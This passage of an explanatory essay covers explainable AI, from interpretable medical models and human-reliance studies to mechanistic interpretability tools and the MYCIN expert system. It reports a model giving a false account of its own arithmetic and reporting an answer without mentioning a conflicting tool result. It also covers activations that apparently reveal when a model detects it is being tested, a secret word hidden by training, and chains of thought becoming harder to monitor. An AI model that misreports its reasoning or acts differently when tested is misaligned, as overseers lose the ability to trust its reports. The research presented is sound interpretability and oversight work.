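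Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a more practical objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). An accurate model helps patients only if doctors act on its advice, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a small mistake, particularly if they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore save more lives. But an explanation could persuade doctors without being faithful, so this argument supports plausible explanations as much as faithful ones. Patients may also agree with London, as Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

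### Does readability cost accuracy?

London's charge depends on readable models being less accurate. The US defence research agency DARPA made this assumption in 2016, when it described an inherent tension between performance and explainability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed it in 2019. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin argues that simple models can generally match neural networks when the data are structured and each item has a natural meaning, like the age and blood pressure columns of a table. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can produce an equally accurate readable one.

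The results from Caruana and colleagues support Rudin. The first three models in this table are sums of separate scores, while the last two combine hundreds of decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Sum of curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
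| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The sum-of-curves model that included pairs of features scored highest on pneumonia and almost matched the best model on hospital readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana reports that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

Some readable models are far shorter. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues published one in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (2015). It estimates the risk of a stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A doctor goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits:

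1. Paralysis on one side of the body and age over 60: 59 percent.
2. Cerebrovascular disorder (disease of the brain's blood vessels): 48 percent.
3. A previous transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke": 24 percent.
4. A narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death: 16 percent.
5. Altered consciousness and age over 60: 16 percent.
6. Age 70 or under: 5 percent.
7. Anyone else: 9 percent.

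*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) says that Letham's stroke model, a decision list, matched the most accurate methods. This is a slight overstatement, since the model had an AUC of about 0.76 and random forests had 0.77. But it did better than CHADS₂, a score doctors already used, which had an AUC of 0.72.

Blackman and Veerapen object that requiring explainability can never improve performance. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model cannot beat the best model overall. That is true, but the difference may be zero, and developers never find the best possible model because their data is limited. A more flexible model may fit peculiarities of that data. Rudin also argues that people who understand a model can improve their data for the next attempt. The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led Caruana and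 colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated those as normal and entered them as zero.

Rudin's claim does not extend to open-ended language. The pneumonia model had 46 facts, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and it needed only ten of those pairs. A loan file of 1,000 tokens has no ready-made columns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50 million possible facts of the form "token 312 is *default*", which make more than a quadrillion pairs. Even pairs would not be enough, since the meaning of "default" may depend on a "never" two sentences earlier and on who is speaking. The pneumonia model also produces only one number, while a language model has to choose every token of an essay or a computer program, and nobody has built a readable model that does this competently.

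Images raise similar difficulties, and for them Grote prefers neural networks with some readable parts to models that are simple throughout. One such network examines mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases, as radiologists do. A lender could similarly have a language model extract the applicant's income, debts and start date from her file, and then use three rules to make the decision. She could then read the reason for the refusal and check the extracted figures, but nobody could read how the language model had arrived at them.

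### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Even an accurate model makes mistakes, and its users need to catch them. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in AI2050's *Community Perspective* that explanations are especially useful for this. A doctor or loan officer who can see which factors a tool used can decide when to overrule it.

For this to work, an explanation must help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and measuring only whether their decisions improve can be misleading. Suppose an AI tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, its users accept 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. If users who reject an answer choose the opposite one, their score rises from 70 to 76. Yet they now catch only 4 of the tool's 20 mistakes, down from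 10, and they would have scored 80 by accepting every answer.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants on whether readable models help people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

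In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that neither could do well just by deferring to the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation. A person and an AI together could do better than either alone, but the explanations did not improve their results. Seeing an explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

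### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, which should be easier to use than a formula. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 participants answer factual questions with help from a language model, whose responses came with or without an explanation. Explanations made participants rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on its wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. An obviously flawed explanation can therefore expose an error, but language models are good at writing explanations without obvious flaws.

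Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that users who read a model's normal explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made users more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to each answer being correct, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from accurately stating the model's uncertainty, which can be done without giving reasons.

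Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two more recent studies with similar results. Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026) found that people often consider a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

Radiologists, however, have benefited from such explanations. In a randomised experiment by Philipp Spitzer and colleagues, *The Effect of Medical Explanations from Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions in Radiology* (2025), radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Some worked alone, while others saw a language model's diagnosis, either by itself, with a list of alternatives, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percent higher than that of radiologists working alone and 7.2 percent higher than that of those who saw only the diagnosis. The researchers think the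 reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

The difference likely arose because radiologists could check the steps against the scan and their own training. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found something similar with a much simpler task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. If checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check it.

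Chan compares this kind of use to using a spellchecker. A writer can see that a correction is right once the software suggests it, so the software doesn't need to give reasons. Chan would let doctors use an opaque model in the same way, as long as they can confirm its suggestion from their own knowledge or from published studies, with an exception for patients who have little left to lose. An explanation helps doctors confirm a suggestion if it tells them where to look.

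An explanation can help people check a model's answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. If a language model correctly points out a shadow on a scan, the radiologist can examine the shadow whether or not it influenced the model's diagnosis. But the radiologist still does not know what influenced the diagnosis, or whether the model will be right about the next patient. Lakkaraju describes showing models' explanations to doctors, who said they would have used exactly the same factors. Yet when researchers changed the values of those factors, the models' outputs stayed the same.

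## Why weights and activations are not an explanation

A developer with full access to a language model can record everything that went into an answer: the weights, the tokens of the prompt, the activations and the random draws that picked each token of the answer. Batson told Frazier and colleagues that every number involved sits on chips in a data centre. The record is exact, and it can't be unfaithful, because it is the computation itself. If the third lender had kept such a record, the real reason for refusing the loan would be somewhere in it.

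Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that if a badly written law required banks to disclose this record, they would send each refused customer a link to a multi-gigabyte file containing all the arithmetic behind the decision. That would comply with the law but satisfy nobody. He says this surprises policymakers, who assume that at least the programmers must know why a network decided as it did, but he has written such programs and reports having "no clue".

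### Two million years of arithmetic

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token, or 70 trillion for a 500-token answer. Someone who read one operation a second, nonstop, would need about 2.2 million years to finish. If the loan file is 1,000 tokens long, processing it adds another 140 trillion operations, which would take a further 4.4 million years to read.

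A language model's record is long, and a small sample of it is no easier to understand than the whole. Some computer-checked proofs run to millions of lines, but each line has a definite meaning, so a mathematician can look up a doubtful step and check it. Suppose a language model has 80 layers, or stages of calculation, and each one passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. Anyone could read the list for one token at one layer in under two and a half hours, but they would learn nothing about the loan from entries like 0.83 and −1.27.

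### What a single number means

Individual weights and activations explain little because a single number rarely has a stable meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that most neurons, the network's simple units, do several apparently unrelated jobs. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. Researchers call this superposition.

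A toy network with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 1 | 0 |
| Gaps in rent history | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| New job | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the applicant may have gaps in her rent history or a new job, and the value of neuron 2 is needed to tell which. This encoding works as long as few concepts are active at once. If she has both, the values add up to −1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, which looks like the opposite of high debt. Real models encode concepts the same way, with thousands of neurons and perhaps millions of concepts.

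The record also doesn't show which steps mattered. Lindsey and colleagues found that much of the activity in Claude is routine, such as representing that a prompt is about numbers. In the loan case, many operations would concern English grammar or the format of a business letter, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the operations through which the rent history affected the decision.

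The Court of Justice held in the Vienna case that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. A language model with 70 billion weights is such a formula, and the weights are its multipliers.

### Explaining a war with electrons

Lee compares the arithmetic record to an explanation of the war in Ukraine in terms of electrons and protons, an analogy Lee credits to the philosopher John Searle. If everything that happens follows from the laws of physics, such an explanation exists in principle. It would be correct but useless to anyone who wanted to know why the war began.

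A historian would explain the war in terms of governments, armies and treaties instead of physics. This account is shorter, and it picks out the differences that would have changed the outcome, which are hard to see in the physics, and leaves out the rest. The war would still have started if any number of electrons had been somewhere else, but it might not have started if a government had made a different decision.

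For Lee, an explanation is a short algorithm that starts from the facts and reaches a conclusion by steps that follow rules people accept. People can manage a few dozen steps at most. To produce an explanation from a language model's record, researchers need units that mean the same thing across prompts, and they need to know which ones affected the answer. Unlike the raw record, a summary can be wrong, so they also have to test it against the model.

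Lee doubts that a short explanation always exists. Neural networks seem to Lee more like the fast, intuitive side of human thinking than the slow, logical side, and the only true explanation of an intuition may be that millions of neurons fired. Researchers can investigate whether a particular answer has a shorter explanation, and they have found one for some answers.

### From numbers to features

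A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something people recognise. Batson's team found one for the tennis player Serena Williams. In the toy network, the features are the three rows of the table.

Researchers can't write that table in advance, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the rows. It approximates each list of activations *h* as a sum of patterns *dᵢ* in amounts *aᵢ*, and training minimises

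‖*h* − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*aᵢ*|

The first term is the approximation error. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Given the activations −0.5 and 0.87, an autoencoder that had learned the toy table would return only "gaps in rent history".

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in that formula rewards patterns for making sense to people. Someone has to name each pattern afterwards by working out what the texts in which it is most active have in common. A name that fits those texts may not fit others.

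Features show which concepts are present, but not how one leads to another. To study those links, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to one token of the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. The researchers first trained a more readable imitation of part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the imitation differed from Claude, and copied the part of Claude's computation that moves information between tokens. They calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

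For instance, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also linked Dallas directly to Austin.

This graph described the imitation, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for capitals, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

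The researchers did the same with a medical case. Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. It had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and chose visual disturbances. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude asked instead about loss of appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Unlike the factors that Lakkaraju's doctors approved of, this supposed reason changed the answer when it was removed.

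Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's answer. Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best test available, but note that the features still come from the imitation. An intervention can show that a pattern affects the answer without proving that the pattern has been named correctly.

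### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition that Batson described is the clearest case of an explanation that differs from the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and found two main routes to the answer, running in parallel:

- **Size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

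Claude needed both routes to reach its answer of 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but their graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before.

Claude's account is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it is false as a report of how the model got there. That matters to someone who wants to predict mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit would also get 85 if its estimate slipped to 89, but it would get 105 if the estimate rose to 101. It could also make such errors in sums that involve no carrying.

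The same last-digit feature was active in other, unexpected places. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so Claude could predict 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, with the last digit expected from the graph.

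### A quarter of prompts, and an hour or two each

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture and longer to test it.

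Each graph explains a single token. Graphs for all 500 tokens of an answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six months of full-time work, which is far less than two million years but still far too slow for a lender. The lender would care about only a few tokens, especially the one that settles the answer as a refusal. But the prompts in the study were short, around 100 tokens according to Frazier, and a loan file may be ten times that. For three prompts in four, the lender might pay for the work and still have no explanation to give.

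### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of this work by training language models to describe activations in English. Their method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a few short descriptions. The reconstructor receives only these descriptions and predicts the original activations. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original.

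The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* the reconstruction, *h̄* the average list, and E the average over many examples. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Since the score itself doesn't require readable English, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries that Claude had written, and penalised it for drifting far from that style.

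A good score shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activations, not that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists words which activate a pattern, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activations. Replacing the claim with one that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

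Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a published verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to a false alternative, and the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2 percent of the claims. This is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence, but the descriptions clearly scored well because of the general topic and not the details. In experiments with artificial data, where the truth was known exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, which were false text that the reconstructor had learned to use anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own system, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score.

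Better evidence comes from the kind of intervention that supported the Dallas graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and let it write the second. Before Claude had written a word, the verbaliser's text mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time.

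The researchers also compared the descriptions with other evidence. In one test, they gave Claude a sum to solve with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same thing. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English speaker in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

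The method still produces descriptions with invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims. Readers can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no text to check for a claim about what the model was thinking.

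This problem is worst when the claim is about a belief the model never expresses. According to the descriptions, Claude knew it was being tested 26 percent of the time on a set of programming problems that developers use to test models, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary use. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the figure, as expected if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld answer that a pattern for "artificial-looking prompt" would behave the same way. The experiments therefore show that Claude's activations distinguish tests from real use, but not that Claude believes it is being tested.

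Another approach, the activation oracle, uses one model to answer researchers' questions about another model's activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked oracles to find a secret word that training had hidden in a model. The oracles were most accurate, and their confidence best predicted whether they were right, when the researchers gave them a list of possible words to score. But an auditor needs a good idea of the possible answers to make such a list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to report it, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

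Two other proposals make the descriptions easier to check. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first turns the activations back into an approximation of the text the model was reading, then has a separate model answer questions from that text. People can inspect the reconstructed text, although it shows what the model read and not what it did with it. Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A simple detector could then score true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the extra training. The model was very small, and someone has to choose the facts in advance.

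Putting activations into words also raises the problem of length again. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each list of activations, so describing a 500-token answer at just one layer would take 250,000 tokens, about the length of a very long novel.

### Can anyone finish the job?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for more work on interpretability, partly because the law requires some decisions to be explainable. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that explaining models through their internal parts is probably hopeless. A large neural network is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such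 a big model. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule works and failures are most dangerous.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's disappointing results. One early technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output, but a 2020 study found that the highlights hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2021, researchers thought they had found the meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of texts. A DeepMind team spent months studying how a model called Chinchilla did one task, but its findings held up less well when the question's format changed slightly. DeepMind later made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

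The argument about size is convincing against a one-paragraph summary of a whole model, but a paragraph can still explain one decision. "Claude got from Dallas to Austin through Texas" leaves out nearly everything about Claude, yet it is a tested explanation of one answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates these two aims and calls an account of a single output a local explanation. The loan applicant needs only a local explanation. The hospital in the pneumonia study needed more because it had to know how the model would treat future patients, so the point about unusual cases still applies there.

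Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour working from the top down. Researchers choose a property such as honesty, find the overall pattern of activity that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. This can work without any account of the smaller parts, but, like altering the loan file, it requires researchers to know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, but expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part. Few people, for example, would have guessed that Claude adds by combining an estimate with a last digit.

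Results since then partly support both sides. Researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty training data, the kind of practical success that Hendrycks and Hiscott had found missing. But the verbaliser that led them to it is itself a language model whose workings nobody can read, so the result does little to support analysing networks part by part.

Anthropic's team has since moved away from that aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that the team had long concentrated on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 18 months and to describing models at other levels. One reason was urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder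 to monitor than its predecessor's. When models write down less of their reasoning, investigators must rely more on activations. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their graphs would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing suspicious in them was only slight evidence that a model was safe.

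## Rule-based systems that answer "why" and "how"

In the 1970s, a doctor could find out why the expert system MYCIN had asked a question by typing one word, whereas Anthropic's researchers need an hour or two to work out how Claude produced a single token. A group at Stanford University began MYCIN in 1972 to help doctors treat serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, so MYCIN asked about the patient, worked out which bacteria were likely and recommended drugs against them. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a consultation in which it asked roughly 50 questions about a 55-year-old man, listed four likely kinds of bacteria and recommended gentamicin, which covers all four, at 119 milligrams every eight hours.

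### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge grew to about 500 if-then rules. Rule 036, for example, applies to an organism that tests negative on the gram stain (a dye that sorts bacteria into two broad groups), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen. The rule identifies the organism as *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium, with a strength of 0.6.

To decide which rules to try, MYCIN used backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it:

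1. Take a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and look up every rule whose conclusion bears on it.
2. Try those rules in turn, checking their premises against the facts so far.
3. If a premise needs a fact that is missing, make that fact a new goal and go back to step 1.
4. If the rules cannot supply the fact, ask the doctor.
5. If the doctor doesn't know either, ignore the rule and try the next one.

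Apart from routine questions such as the patient's name, every question therefore has a rule behind it, and that rule is there because of a goal. MYCIN recorded all this in a history tree. Each entry in the tree is a goal, with the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried. For each rule, the tree also shows whether it succeeded and, if it failed, why. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of one, which looks roughly like this:

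- Identity of organism 1: question 7, then Rule 009 (failed) and Rule 003 (succeeded)
  - Gram stain of organism 1: question 11
  - Category of organism 1, which Rule 003 needs: Rule 037 (succeeded)
    - Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which Rule 037 needs: question 15

The history tree is a trace, complete with failed attempts such as Rule 009.

### What the numbers mean

Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each fact and each rule. A certainty factor of 1 means that a fact is definitely true, and −1 means that it is definitely false. A conclusion can be no more certain than the weakest premise behind it, so MYCIN took the lowest certainty factor among the premises and multiplied it by the rule's own:

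CF(conclusion) = CF(rule) × min(CF(premise 1), …, CF(premise *n*))

If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the combined strength is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In one consultation, the doctor's guess gave *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74.

These numbers are not probabilities. In the same consultation, MYCIN assigned 0.74 to *E. coli*, 0.7 to *Bacteroides* and 0.4 to *Klebsiella* as the identity of one organism. These add up to 1.84, but an organism has only one identity, so the probabilities could not total more than 1. Clancey explains that the numbers in many rules mix how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing drugs. A doctor who reads "0.4" therefore can't tell whether the disease is fairly common, or rare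 but too dangerous to leave untreated.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on how the Stanford group tested MYCIN, reports that Clancey and Cooper varied the precision of the certainty factors over a wide range and found that the program's decisions hardly changed. The medical content of the rules, which doctors could read, mattered more.

### Asking WHY, then HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that Edward Shortliffe, who described the first version of MYCIN in his dissertation, added a command called RULE, which printed the current rule in Lisp, the language MYCIN was written in. The group realised that if the rule were printed in English, a doctor could see why MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

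In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN is trying to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN first restates the question in full to show the doctor how it has interpreted "why". It then replies that the doctor's answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's premises are already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining premise is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is true, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

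The doctor types WHY again, which now means "why does the category matter?" MYCIN responds with Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. One premise of the rule already holds because the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. If the organism also has the same need for air as a member of the category, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

MYCIN numbers each premise it prints, so the doctor next types HOW 1.3 to ask how it concluded "facultative". MYCIN answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

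Each WHY moves up one level of the history tree, here from the hospital question to the category and then to the identity. HOW moves down from a premise to the rules or answers that established it. The doctor can keep asking either one. In another of van Melle's examples, three WHYs lead from a question about an enzyme in a blood sample to the decision about which organisms need treatment.

A doctor who disagrees with MYCIN can therefore find exactly where. If the infection did not begin in hospital, Rule 037 gives the Enterobacteriaceae a certainty factor of 0.64, which is the rule's own factor (0.8) multiplied by that of its weakest premise, the one about oxygen (also 0.8). The doctor might object to that premise, to the rule, or to the answer to question 11, which could have been mistyped.

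After the consultation, doctors could also ask why MYCIN had *not* done something. One asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN's answer cited Rule 033, which could have led to that conclusion but required a round organism, and this one was a rod. In another case, the answer was that MYCIN had skipped Rule 112 because the rule would have led to circular reasoning, and the doctor could choose to have that reasoning printed. Such answers are useful to a doctor who already has a different diagnosis in mind.

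WHY and HOW gave faithful explanations because they reported rules and answers from the history tree. To explain why MYCIN had skipped a rule, Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built into it their own knowledge of how the program selected rules. But these explanations could have become false if someone had changed the selection code without updating the routines.

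### Turning Lisp into English

Nobody had to write an English version of each rule. The group built the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, and gave each part a template with blanks to fill in. In Lisp, the first premise of Rule 036 is

`(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`

SAME tests whether an attribute of an object has a given value. CNTXT stands for the object, here an organism, GRAM is the attribute and GRAMNEG is the value. Filling in the template produces "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg". CONCLUDE, which is used for conclusions, has blanks for the object, attribute and value, and for the certainty of the premises and of the rule. MYCIN also put certainty factors into words, so 0.8 became "strongly suggestive evidence" and 0.4 became "weakly suggestive evidence".

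A new rule made from the same parts needed no extra text, and the English always matched the Lisp the program ran. The templates also let MYCIN search its own rules. To find every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it looked for CONCLUDE clauses with *Neisseria* in the blank for the value.

The program's command of English was otherwise crude. It interpreted typed questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. It did not keep track of the conversation, so the doctor had to name the organism in every question. It also could not answer whether two organisms were the same, so the doctor had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

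Templates work because GRAM means the same thing in every rule, unlike an activation in a language model.

### MYCIN against the specialists

The Stanford group tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two tests, specialists reviewed its advice on blood infections and approved of about 75 percent of it. The group had hoped for at least 90 percent, but nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that the program could not tell how sick the patient was.

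The third test, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used the records of ten patients with meningitis. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN had chosen the cases for their difficulty. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received and put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was acceptable, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

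| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases in which most judges approved (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Hospital resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

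The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable infection, but they used more drugs than MYCIN. In eight cases they prescribed two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues describe MYCIN as relatively selective.

MYCIN had the highest score, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, but the best Stanford specialist received 50. The judges also disagreed with each other about four times in ten. In a later analysis, Reed Letsinger scored the judges' own prescriptions by the opinions of the other judges, and half of the judges did better than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own. The evidence supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, but not that it was better.

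This result is evidence against the idea that a readable system must be inaccurate, at least in a narrow field with well-defined facts. It doesn't show whether MYCIN's explanations were useful, because the judges saw only prescriptions. MYCIN never entered clinical use, so nobody learned whether WHY and HOW would have helped doctors catch its mistakes on real patients.

### What doctors said they wanted

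Doctors at least claimed to want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 of them in about 1980. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for a computer adviser on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the average ratings:

| Requirement | Rating | Rank |
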